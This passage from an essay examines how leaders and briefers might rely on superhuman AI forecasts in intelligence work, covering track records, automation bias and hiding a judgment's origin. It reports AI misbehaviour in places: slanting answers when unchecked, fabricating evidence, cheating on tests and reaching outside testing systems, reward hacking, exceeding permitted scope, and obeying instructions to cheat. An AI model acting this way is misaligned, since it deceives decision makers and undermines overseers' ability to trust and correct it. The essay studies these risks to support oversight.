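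Even with 64 forecasts, a briefer would detect such a source only about half the time, and detecting it four times out of five would take about 140. The forecasts also have to be independent. If all 64 concern the same war, one misunderstanding could make most of them wrong, so together they may provide little more evidence than a single forecast.

### Where a record cannot be built

An AI system can answer hundreds of questions in a day, so for short-range questions like those in the Metaculus contests, the main delay is waiting for the outcomes. Rare events are much harder. The same formula gives these rough figures:

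| Stated probability | Error to detect | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 points | 64 |
| 80% | 5 points | 256 |
| 1% | 1 point | about 400 |

In the last row, the system gives a surprise attack a 1% chance when the true chance is 2%. The president would want to know that the risk was twice as high, but a briefer would need about 400 comparable cases to notice.

Long-range forecasts are also hard to check, because a ten-year forecast takes ten years to score, and by then the agency will have replaced the system many times. Testing the system on past events would be quicker, but its training data may include the outcomes.

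Other forecasts change the events they describe. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system gives each of 100 possible attacks an 80% chance. Leaders act on 50 of the warnings, and each time their action halves the chance of an attack. About 40 attacks follow the ignored warnings, and about 20 follow the warnings leaders acted on. The total is about 60 attacks instead of 80, so the system looks about 20 points overconfident because leaders acted on some of its warnings.

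Lehner and colleagues reply that this is a reason to measure the effect, for example by scoring separately the forecasts that leaders acted on. They saw no sign of the effect in their own data. But eight of their ten reports came from the commercial publishers Jane's and Stratfor, and governments may have been less likely to act on those than on official warnings.

*Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner, 2026) argues that politics will always be harder to predict than the weather because governments react to one another, whereas carrying an umbrella does not stop the rain. Brenner, who once headed American counterintelligence policy, also warns against relying on precedent. Before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States flew no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days. Lacking photographs, CIA analysts concluded that Moscow had not placed offensive missiles there, since it had never done such a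 thing before. Brenner thinks a system trained only on historical data would tend to make the same mistake. Human analysts made this one, so the case doesn't show that a machine would do worse, but it does show how a source with a good record in ordinary times can fail when an adversary does something new.

Published tests do little to fill these gaps. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) screened 79,954 records of research published since 2018 and found only 12 papers that evaluated AI on foreign policy. Seven used games such as *Diplomacy*, and the other five included studies of escalation in wargames and of bias about disputed territory. The survey found a lack of realistic settings, shared public data, comparable measures of success, and tests of interpersonal skills such as building trust. Governments may have classified tests that the survey could not count.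 A briefer with access to them would be better informed than the public, but the president would still have to take the briefer's word for the results.

Pozniak and Sania recommend testing smaller parts of the work, such as whether a system cites its evidence faithfully, keeps caveats and detects omissions. Staff can check these even when nobody can check the final judgment.

### Vetting the system as a source

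Intelligence officers have long had to judge agents whose reports they could not confirm. They ask whether the agent could have known what he reports, why he is reporting it, how his earlier reports turned out, and whether someone else might be feeding him information. Collectors failed to vet Curveball, whose false stories helped make the case for the Iraq war. A briefer can ask a model's developer the same four questions about the model, and the answers can be tested on the model itself.

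A model's access depends on which documents it received and whether it could read them. Brenner notes that a system can have plenty of data and still lack what it needs, because countries like North Korea are hard to spy on and classification rules keep some material out. Unlike an honest agent who missed a meeting, a model that could not open a file might not report the failure. The models that Wen and colleagues studied even made up evidence to support their answers.

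In the border example, the unread file might be the latest satellite photographs. The system could base its 70% estimate on older ones without saying so, and a briefer who read only the finished analysis would have no reason to ask. Staff can test for this by removing an important file and checking whether the system reports that it is missing.

Training can give a model something that works like a motive, even though the model has no debts or grudges. For example, training on people's approval rewards a model for convincing them, whether or not it is right. If graders preferred confident answers, an analytic system might learn to give them even when the president needed to hear about doubts.

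The briefer should therefore ask what the developer rewarded the model for in training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of human approval, their models' wrong answers misled people far less often. Training against an opponent may also help. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model that trained alone earned rising rewards from an AI judge while its accuracy fell. Models that trained by debating an opponent reached higher accuracy and kept it.

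Past reporting includes what a system has said about its own work, which the briefer should compare with the facts wherever he can. It also includes test scores, which he should treat with care because UK AISI has found frontier models cheating in capability tests. In one cybersecurity test that a setup mistake had made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems. Forecasts of future events are harder to cheat on because there is no answer to find yet.

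Finally, someone may be manipulating the source. Brenner warns that adversaries create false information systematically and that AI has made this easier. A foreign service could not practice its forgeries on a particular analyst in Washington, but if it could use the same commercial model as the CIA, it could try forged documents until one changed the estimate. Staff could look for this weakness before an adversary does by adding a forged report to the file and seeing how far the 70% moves.

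These tests are cheaper and easier to repeat than any test a case officer can run on a human agent. But they show only how the system behaves during testing, and it may behave differently when the president relies on it.

### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

People often trust an expert on difficult questions because the expert has done well on easier ones. A patient who needs a rare operation has some reason to prefer a surgeon with excellent results in common ones. An AI system that correctly forecasts troop movements has presumably learned something about armies, which should also help it explain why an army is massing.

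The argument is strongest when the briefer chooses the checked questions at random. Many judgments are "uncheckable" only because checking them would take experts weeks. An agency could randomly pick 64 of a year's 1,000 judgments and investigate them thoroughly. If the system could not tell which ones the agency would pick, its accuracy on the 64 would be a fair guide to its accuracy on the rest. This would not work for questions that nobody can settle, such as what a foreign leader would have done if the president had acted differently.

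A misaligned system, meaning one with aims its developers did not intend, could exploit this kind of trust by answering accurately when someone could check and slanting its answers when nobody could. Suppose the staff think there is a 10% chance that their system does this. The system then makes 64 good forecasts on checkable questions. An honest system would have done the same, so the chance is still 10%. Meanwhile, leaders may have come to rely on the system much more.

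The system could behave this way without a hidden plan. If it had learned to get high grades, its analysis would be accurate where the grade depended on outcomes and persuasive where the grade depended only on a reader's opinion.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced the model of that name as the company's most aligned and told users they could trust the model's judgment with more tasks. The evidence included a test of whether models exceed their permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in the released product, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. A LessWrong commentary, also called *GPT-6 Astra*, objects that results from everyday test tasks cannot support such broad claims about alignment. The improvement is still worth having, but a system that behaves well in tests may not behave well elsewhere.

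A track record can show that a system has a low average error on a set of tasks, but this does not protect against a system that chooses when to mislead. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes low average error from a stricter, theoretical standard that does. That standard limits how often a checker accepts false claims, whatever strategy the other side uses.

An agency can partly test for slant by asking the system questions that look uncheckable but whose answers the agency secretly knows, perhaps from an agent inside the foreign ministry. If the system slants a quarter of its answers to such questions, the chance that it answers 20 of them without being caught is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. This assumes that the staff recognize every slanted answer and that the system cannot tell these questions from real ones. The second assumption becomes harder to defend as systems improve,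 and an agency has few such secrets to use up on tests.

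## Do people follow AI advice too much or too little?

Even a system that passes every test can lead to bad decisions if people trust its advice too much or too little, and they do both. In 2003, two accidents involving American Patriot missile batteries killed three allied airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame an error in an automated aid and an organizational habit of defaulting to the automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

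Automation bias means relying on an automated aid more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. Researchers usually study both by asking people a question, showing them advice and letting them revise their answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures. The "switch fraction" is how often people change their answer to match the advice, and the "weight of advice" is how far they move toward it. If a president thinks an attack is 20% likely, is told it is 80% likely and settles on 50%, the weight of advice is one half. Whether that is too much or too little depends on how good the advice was.

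### Civilians, cadets and aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge the shape of the wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from a supposed AI or human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested or still in training, and could change their answer. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong.

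Reliance on the AI rose and then fell as people's familiarity with AI increased. The least familiar people had a 19% chance of switching their answer after the AI's advice, compared with 29% for the moderately familiar and 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI tend to overrate it. A minister who has used a chatbot for a few months might do the same.

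But they measured switched answers, not mistakes. Switching was often sensible, because participants correctly identified an average of only 2.65 out of five aircraft in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, and the aid had supposedly undergone extensive testing.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. After adjusting for skill in the practice rounds and other differences, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. Cadets also switched answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested aid as for one still in training, while civilians hardly distinguished between them. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, which may explain these differences, but the experiment can't confirm this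 because it did not vary the training and the two surveys were three years apart.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in about 44% of trials and civilians in about 45%, much more often than they followed wrong advice. These figures are hard to interpret because the cadets' total of 516 trials seems to include rounds in which a cadet's first answer already matched the advice and there was nothing to reject. The total is close to the number of easy rounds in which cadets received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 of the conditions ≈ 524). It is therefore unclear how often cadets refused good advice that contradicted them.

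### Experts, officials and leaders

Experience offers some protection against bad advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was an AI. Their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong, but it fell less among more experienced radiologists.

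A better system can make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes another study in which recruiters with a high-quality AI evaluated résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. This is a particular danger with superhuman analysis. If the system has been right about the border for months, the briefer may stop checking its estimate against last year's fuel deliveries before repeating it.

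The people in these experiments had little reason to prefer one answer to another. A cadet doesn't care whether a picture shows a friendly aircraft, but a president who told voters that a neighboring country's army would never attack has a strong reason to want a forecast that agrees. That president may be prone to selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits what one already believes.

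Researchers in the Netherlands showed people a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But with both kinds of adviser, they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants. The Netherlands had just had a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm used to detect benefit fraud, which may have made the officials more cautious.

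Power may also make people less willing to take advice. Kelly See and colleagues found in 2011 that people with more power took less advice, partly because they were more confident in their own judgment. Still, *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that 27% of the 2,060 American federal policymakers and senior staff surveyed said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. The survey did not test whether AI made their views more accurate.

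The percentages from these experiments probably don't apply to a president. He has more than ten seconds to decide and a staff who can check things for him, which should protect him from some bad advice. But he also has more confidence and a bigger stake in the answer than a survey participant, so he may be more likely to reject good advice he dislikes. The results for cadets and radiologists suggest that training and experience reduce mistakes without eliminating them, and leaders are probably no exception.

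### How much explanation to give

A briefer has to decide how much of the machine's reasoning to relay. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of longer explanations on 179 American online participants, using models that are now old. Participants read a model's answer to a difficult question and estimated the probability that it was right. Some explanations stated only how sure the model was, in about nine words. Others added a sentence or two of reasons, and the longest typically ran 60 to 120 words.

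People became more confident in the answer as the explanation got longer, but they did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, a participant who read long explanations had about a 54% chance of rating the right one higher. With the nine-word explanations the chance was 57%, and guessing would give 50%. The models' own internal probabilities did much better, at 75% to 78%.

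Most of the participants knew little about the subjects, so an expert on the neighboring army might benefit more from a long explanation than they did. But presidents hear about many subjects outside their expertise. If the briefer spends five minutes on the reasons for one forecast and ten seconds on another, the president may believe the first more just because he heard more about it. It makes sense to include a detail only if the president could check it or act on it, or if he asks for it.

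### Combining people with a stronger machine

Steyvers and colleagues also let participants answer the multiple-choice questions themselves after seeing the model's answer. The model wasn't good, but participants still made its answers worse when they overruled it. They were right on 33% of those questions, and the model was right on 39%.

A briefer faces the same choice with a much better forecaster. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence on this choice, combining the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The paper measures effects with Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two groups in standard deviations. A value of 0.5 counts as a medium-sized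 effect.

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The result depended heavily on which one that was. If people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). If the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than leaving the AI alone (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one of the experiments, with the same design and an equally accurate AI, illustrate this:

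| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. People who were bad at spotting fake hotel reviews could not tell which of the AI's answers to overrule. A briefer is in the same position on questions where the analysis really is superhuman.

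Most of these experiments predate current AI systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. A newer analysis in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI up to October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers test the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 when eight outliers are removed. AI agents did nearly all the work of finding and coding the papers, and the researchers made only small checks, so some errors probably remain.

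Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This suggests the briefer could check whether the system's analysis included the latest photographs and leave the probability estimate to the system. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the studies that divided the work may also have differed from the others in other ways.

Few of these experiments were about forecasting. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *AI-augmented predictions* that AI assistants made people's forecasts more accurate. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that accuracy improved even with an assistant whose instructions made it overconfident. But people who forecast better with an AI's help may still be less accurate than the AI alone.

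*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot that compared people's forecasts with prices on the prediction market Polymarket. Most people either deferred to the model and did as well as it did, or used it to confirm an earlier guess and did worse than the model alone. A minority reasoned with the model and matched or beat the market. Some briefers may belong to that minority, but they would need a record of their own forecasts to know.

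### The cost of softening a forecast

Suppose new photographs raise the system's estimate of a border crossing to 80%. The briefer remembers several false alarms, thinks 80% is too high and tells the president 60%. If the system is well calibrated on such questions and the briefer knows nothing it doesn't, the expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are:

Reporting 80%: 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

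Reporting 60%: 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.20

Reporting 60% has the same expected score as telling the president that the attack is certain (0.8 × 0² + 0.2 × 1² = 0.20), though the briefer probably thinks of 60% as the cautious choice. Changing the forecast in either direction worsens the expected score by the square of the change, here 0.2² = 0.04. A five-point change worsens it by only 0.0025, so small adjustments do little harm and are seldom worth arguing about.

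Lowering a forecast from 80% to 60% improves its score only if the true chance is below 70%. Some of the system's 80% forecasts will be that much too high, even if it is perfectly calibrated overall, but the briefer has to know which ones to gain from lowering them.

Sometimes the decision maker does have relevant information that the AI lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in 1954. Suppose an equation gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the movies tonight, but his doctor then reports that the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would ignore the equation, because it doesn't account for the broken leg, which obviously affects whether he will go.

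The briefer's equivalent might be a conversation last night in which the army's commander told the ambassador that his troops would return to barracks on Friday. The commander could be lying, but suppose the briefer judges that he would be four times as likely to say this if no attack were coming as if one were. The machine's 80% forecast means odds of 4 to 1 in favor of an attack, and the news reduces them to 1 to 1, or 50%. If the briefer's judgment is right, reporting 50% has an expected score of 0.25, while staying at 80% has a worse expected score of 0.34. Never adjusting the machine's forecast can therefore hurt accuracy more than softening it without a reason.

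The briefer should first check whether the ambassador's cable was already among the system's inputs, to avoid counting the same news twice. If it wasn't, and the classification rules allow it, staff can add the cable and run the system again. They should keep both results.

Meehl's broken-leg exception is easy to abuse because almost any doubt can feel like special knowledge. A general sense that an army usually bluffs does not qualify, because the system has probably read more about the army's past behavior than the briefer has. Another reason for caution is that Meehl found simple formulas usually predicted at least as well as clinicians, even though the clinicians could use everything they had noticed about a patient.

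A person who is less accurate than the machine and has no special knowledge can still help if he makes different mistakes from the machine's. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found this with the roles reversed. An AI that was less accurate than prediction markets still added information to their prices. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* likewise argues for using superforecasters and AI together.

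How much weight the weaker forecaster should get is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the system typically misses the true chance by 10 percentage points and the ambassador by 20, and that their errors are unrelated. The errors add 0.1² = 0.01 to the system's average Brier score and 0.2² = 0.04 to the ambassador's. Mixing the two forecasts gives:

| Weight on system / ambassador | Added to the Brier score |
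|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0.0100 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.5² × 0.01 + 0.5² × 0.04 = 0.0125 |
| 80% / 20% | 0.8² × 0.01 + 0.2² × 0.04 = 0.0080 |

Weighting the two forecasts equally is worse than ignoring the ambassador, but giving him a fifth of the weight is better than ignoring him. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both rely on the same agent, the best weight for the ambassador would be zero. An agency can estimate these weights only from a long record of both forecasters. A briefer who combines the forecasts by intuition could easily choose a weight that makes the result less accurate.

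### Reporting an adjustment

These calculations imply that, on questions where the machine has proved the better forecaster, the briefer should report its estimate unchanged and give any adjusted estimate separately, with the reason. For example, he could tell the president, "The system's estimate is 80%. I would put it at 50%, because it hasn't seen what the commander told our ambassador last night."

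The president can then judge the reason for himself. If he knows that the commander has lied to ambassadors before, he can go back to 80%, which he could not do if he had heard only 50%. The rule also covers corrections for a known bias, such as the underconfidence that Mandel and Barnes found in Canadian analysts. The briefer would give the corrected figure next to the original and explain that the correction is based on the system's record.

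If the agency keeps both figures, it can also check whether a briefer's adjustments help. When a briefer lowers 80% to 60%, his Brier score worsens by 0.12 if the event happens and improves by 0.28 if it does not. If the system was right about the 80%, his score worsens by 0.04 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.16. By the two-standard-error rule of thumb, the agency would need about (2 × 0.16 / 0.04)² = 64 such adjustments to show that they were making the forecasts less accurate. Well before then, it could see from the file whether he only adjusted forecasts that the president would dislike.

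The rule does not apply to questions on which the machine has no such record, like why the army is massing or what would make it stop. Vaccaro and colleagues' results even suggest that combining the machine with an experienced analyst might work best on these questions, provided the analyst is better at them than the machine.

One objection to reporting two figures is that the president can pick the one he likes. Selective adherence makes this likely, and a president who promised that there would be no attack will prefer 50% to 80%. He couldn't choose if he were given a single figure, but he could still ignore it, and he wouldn't know that someone had changed it. If both figures were on file, people could at least tell afterwards that he had seen the higher one.

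A more difficult objection is that the briefer may have to soften a forecast for the president to consider it at all. Suppose the AI forecasts an 80% chance of an attack and the president believes the chance is 20%. If he would dismiss 80% as alarmist but accept 60%, the softened figure would leave him much closer to the AI's forecast.

Usually, though, people move part of the way toward advice. If the president starts at 20% and gives the advice a weight of one half, he ends up at 50% after hearing the honest figure of 80%, but at only 40% after hearing a softened figure of 60%. The psychologist Ilan Yaniv found in 2004 that people give advice less weight the further it is from their own opinion, which is some reason to soften the figure. But the honest figure is 60 points from the president's view and the softened one is only 40 points away, so the honest figure still moves him further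 unless he gives it less than two-thirds of the weight he would give the softened one.

The briefer can rarely know the president's mind that precisely. If the president learns that his briefer shades unwelcome forecasts, he will start to correct for it, and may then overcorrect when the briefer has passed on the machine's figure unchanged.

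## How can a briefing hide who or what reached the judgment?

A president can allow for a briefer's or a machine's tendencies only if he knows which of them produced the figure he is hearing. Laundering makes this impossible by hiding a judgment's origin or the choices that shaped it. A briefer may launder a judgment on purpose, to protect his reputation or to get the decision he wants. Laundering also happens when busy people copy text between documents without recording where it came from.

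### A machine's judgment presented as a person's

An analyst with no view of his own might copy into a draft the AI system's estimate that an army is 70% likely to cross the border. If the briefer then credits the estimate to "our analysts", the president will assume it came from people who have followed that army for years. But if he asks what convinced them, nobody can answer from their own knowledge.

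West Midlands Police in England made a similar mistake in 2025. The force gave a local safety group an intelligence report that helped justify banning supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham. The report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. According to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, repeatedly denied to Parliament that the force had used AI. In January 2026 he apologized and told MPs that the fictitious match had come from Microsoft's Copilot, according to *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026), a Guardian report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

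According to Firstpost, Guildford wrote that he had first blamed Google and that his belief was "honestly held". If so, he did not know the true origin and could not have disclosed it. A record of who had used which tool would have let him answer correctly the first time.

People also have a reason to hide their use of AI. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors, people who disclosed that they had used AI were consistently trusted less than people who did not disclose it (Schilke and Reimann, 2025, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use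 can backfire, research shows*). Trust still fell when people said they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its work.

In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann report a follow-up experiment on why disclosing AI use reduces trust. They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a coworker. Some participants saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the others saw only a loading symbol. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation. Participants who knew he had used ChatGPT thought his way of working was less typical, and that he was less committed to his job and less authentic. These opinions statistically accounted for the loss of trust.

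The sample was small, though a replication found the same pattern. Many people also especially want a human to write a dismissal letter. Still, an analyst who expects colleagues to think he is avoiding work has a motive not to mention the machine's role.

### A person's preference presented as the machine's

Laundering can also present a human opinion as a machine's. Suppose an aide who wants to send troops tells the system to give special weight to the dangers of waiting. The system estimates a 70% chance of an attack, and the aide tells the president that even the AI, which has no stake in the matter, expects one. Unlike a leader who cherry-picks among finished judgments, this aide has shaped the judgment itself before anyone else sees it.

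Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned between one and six cents for each, depending on the number they reported, so they could earn more by lying. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or gave a simple program instructions for reporting them:

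| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example reports to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, in which participants could choose whether to delegate, found almost the same rates. Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more easily when they do not have to state the lie explicitly. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, which makes the contrast look larger than it is, but the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead.

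Most aides would instruct an AI in ordinary language. When participants did this, about a quarter said they had asked for some cheating, roughly as many as when the instructions were explicit rules. In the die-roll task, they asked for no more cheating from machines than from human helpers.

The language models followed instructions to cheat much more often than people did. Across the die-roll task and a second task about declaring income for tax, human helpers obeyed only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models obeyed about 95% of them in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. These models are old, and the rates may not apply to current ones. Misreporting a die roll is plainly dishonest, but a request to stress the dangers of waiting could be legitimate guidance, so even a scrupulous model might have no reason to refuse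 it.

Warnings reduced the cheating. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting, which the researchers added to the end of the user's instructions. An agency's software could add a similar ban to every request for an estimate, but an aide who could reach the model another way could avoid it.

Participants who could choose a helper based on its past reports preferred dishonest helpers, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. An office with several models could likewise favor the one whose past answers it liked, without writing any biased instructions.

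### Asking until the wanted answer appears

An aide can also keep the instructions neutral and ask again until he gets the number he wants. Suppose the system's answers to reasonable rewordings of the border question average 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and follow a bell curve. The highest of ten independent answers will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

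40 + 1.54 × 10 ≈ 55

More attempts give the aide a higher number to report:

| Number of runs | Average highest answer | Chance that at least one exceeds 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 16% |
| 3 | 48% | 40% |
| 10 | 55% | 82% |
| 100 | 65% | Almost 100% |

If the aide runs the system ten times, he can probably find an answer that makes an attack more likely than not, at about 55%, and show the president the unedited output. A colleague who opposes sending troops could report the lowest of ten answers, about 25%. The two men would have picked different answers from the same spread, but the president would think the system had changed its forecast by 30 points.

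The effect would be smaller if the rewordings were nearly identical, because the answers would probably vary less. An analyst can also inflate the estimate without meaning to. If he expects an attack, he may decide that a prompt was badly written when it returns 35%, then keep rewording it until the answer reaches 55%. He can avoid this by choosing the wordings before he sees any answers and reporting the average and the range. The president can work back from 55% to about 40% only if he knows that 55% was the highest of ten answers and how much they varied.

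### One model's opinion counted several times

Suppose the president thinks a crossing is 20% likely, or odds of 1 to 4. He then reads a report, based on the AI system's analysis, that should triple the odds to 3 to 4. The probability rises to 3/7, or about 43%.

The next day another agency sends him the same finding in different words, without mentioning the system. If he treats it as new evidence and triples the odds again, they become 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. A third version would take him to 87%, though nothing at the border has changed since the first report. If 43% is the right figure, believing 69% worsens his expected Brier score by about 0.07, which is more than softening an 80% forecast to 60% would.

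Before the Iraq war, repeated reports from one source misled readers. An AI system can make such repetition harder to notice by rewriting the same finding for each agency, with a new headline and a different order of evidence. An analyst may then repeat the finding without knowing its source. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, warns that analysts may not know when or how an AI tool helped produce the findings they build on.

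Agreement between two reports from the same model can still be useful evidence. If the second agency gave the model different documents, its report might raise the odds by a fifth, which would move the president's estimate from 43% to 47%. But he can make this small an adjustment only if he knows that both agencies used the same model.

### Blaming the machine when the advice fails

Suppose the AI estimates a 70% chance of an attack, and the briefer raises it to 90% without telling the president. The president evacuates the embassy, no attack comes, and the briefer says the AI was wrong. The absence of an attack would not prove that the 70% estimate was wrong. A human analyst could complain that the briefer had changed the figure, but nobody can defend the AI's original estimate without a record of it.

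In the police case, "AI error" explains only part of what went wrong. Copilot invented the match, but officers put it in an intelligence report without checking that it had taken place. Firstpost also reports an unrelated error, in which an assistant chief constable told MPs that Jewish representatives had supported the ban. The force later withdrew the claim because its records contained no such support.

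In January 2025, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, issued a directive titled *Artificial Intelligence*. It holds staff accountable for analysis and decisions derived from AI, and requires that they be able to challenge and reject the AI's recommendations.

Responsibility is less clear when the system is better than the staff. A briefer cannot fairly be blamed for missing an error in reasoning that no human could follow. But he can be responsible for choosing the system, wording the question, checking the inputs and relaying the answer accurately. The leader is still responsible for the decision. British ministers blurred that responsibility during the pandemic when they said they were "following the science", and leaders who said they were "following the AI" would blur it too.

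### Rules about provenance

In December 2024 ODNI issued ICS 206-01, a sourcing standard for intelligence that draws on public and commercial information. Pangea Research explains that the previous version, from 2017, did not mention AI, while the new one treats an AI tool as a source. Analysts must give enough detail for a reader to judge what the tool contributed and how far to trust it. These details include the model version and prompt for a generative system, or the accuracy rate for one that identifies objects in photographs. When data comes through an intermediary, the citation should also identify the original owner or creator and any changes to the data.

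Chris Rasmussen, an ODNI adviser, said analysts could now cite an AI system's inferences, judgments or scores and explain how it reached them, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*. Such citations would show when a judgment presented as a person's came from a machine, and could help readers notice when two reports relied on the same model.

Such citations would do less to reveal repeated prompting. Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces the standard's example for generative AI, which names a made-up platform and quotes a prompt asking for a report on Beijing. The example does not include the number of runs or any other prompts the analyst tried. An aide could get ten answers and cite only the highest, and the citation would still be accurate. The standard concerns public and commercial information, so it does not settle how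 to cite a system that analyzes agents' reports and intercepted calls.

The ODNI directive on AI is broader and requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the intelligence they receive. But agencies can omit the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods. The requirement also does not cover free public tools that staff use lawfully, without modification, and on the same terms as the public. So an analyst who took a judgment from a free chatbot might not have to label it under this directive.

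McMahon, an American intelligence analyst who wrote the 2024 paper during a fellowship at Harvard, proposed changing the agencies' general analytic standards to make clear who is responsible for an AI-assisted judgment. Analysts using generative AI would have to "rely on their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. An analyst could not then pass along a chatbot's answer and disown it later.

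The proposal works well for a tool that is weaker than the analyst. With superhuman analysis, however, it could encourage analysts to hide the source of a judgment. An analyst who cannot follow the system's reasoning would have to leave out its estimate, however good its record, or adopt the estimate as his own and invent reasons for it. It would be more honest to let him attribute the estimate to the system and make him responsible for checking the system's record and inputs.

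In June 2026 Pfaff proposed that agencies distinguish AI contributions from human ones and describe the prompts used to produce the AI contributions. Pfaff also recommended keeping audit logs and reviewing cases in which AI-derived judgments led to mistakes. These measures would make it harder to blame the AI for a change that a person had made.

Separating the analyst's contributions from the AI's may be difficult if, as Pfaff also argues, generative AI influences how analysts frame a problem. Suppose the system suggests that the fuel deliveries are the key to the border question, and the analyst then investigates them and writes every word of the report himself. A log of his exchanges with the system would show where the idea came from, but marking AI-written sentences would not, because the report contains none.

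Written labels also do little for a president who prefers to listen. He will know where the judgment came from only if the briefer tells him. Few members of Congress read the arguments behind the dissents in the 2002 Iraq estimate, and a note about an AI system at the back of a briefing book could go unread too.

### Could a label make a leader ignore good analysis?

Schilke and Reimann's experiments suggest that honesty about AI has a price. Suppose again that the president starts at 20% and moves halfway toward a forecast of 80%, to 50%. If learning that the forecast came from an AI made him give it a fifth less weight, in line with the 20% drop in trust in graphic designers, he would end up at only 44%:

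20 + 0.4 × (80 − 20) = 44

If 80% is right, the label worsens his expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.29. A briefer who softens an 80% forecast to 60% causes the same 0.04 loss, so the objection is worth taking seriously.

But those experiments measured trust in the person who used AI, which may not translate directly into the weight a president gives a forecast. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two earlier experiments on the content itself, in which people believed news from generative AI less.

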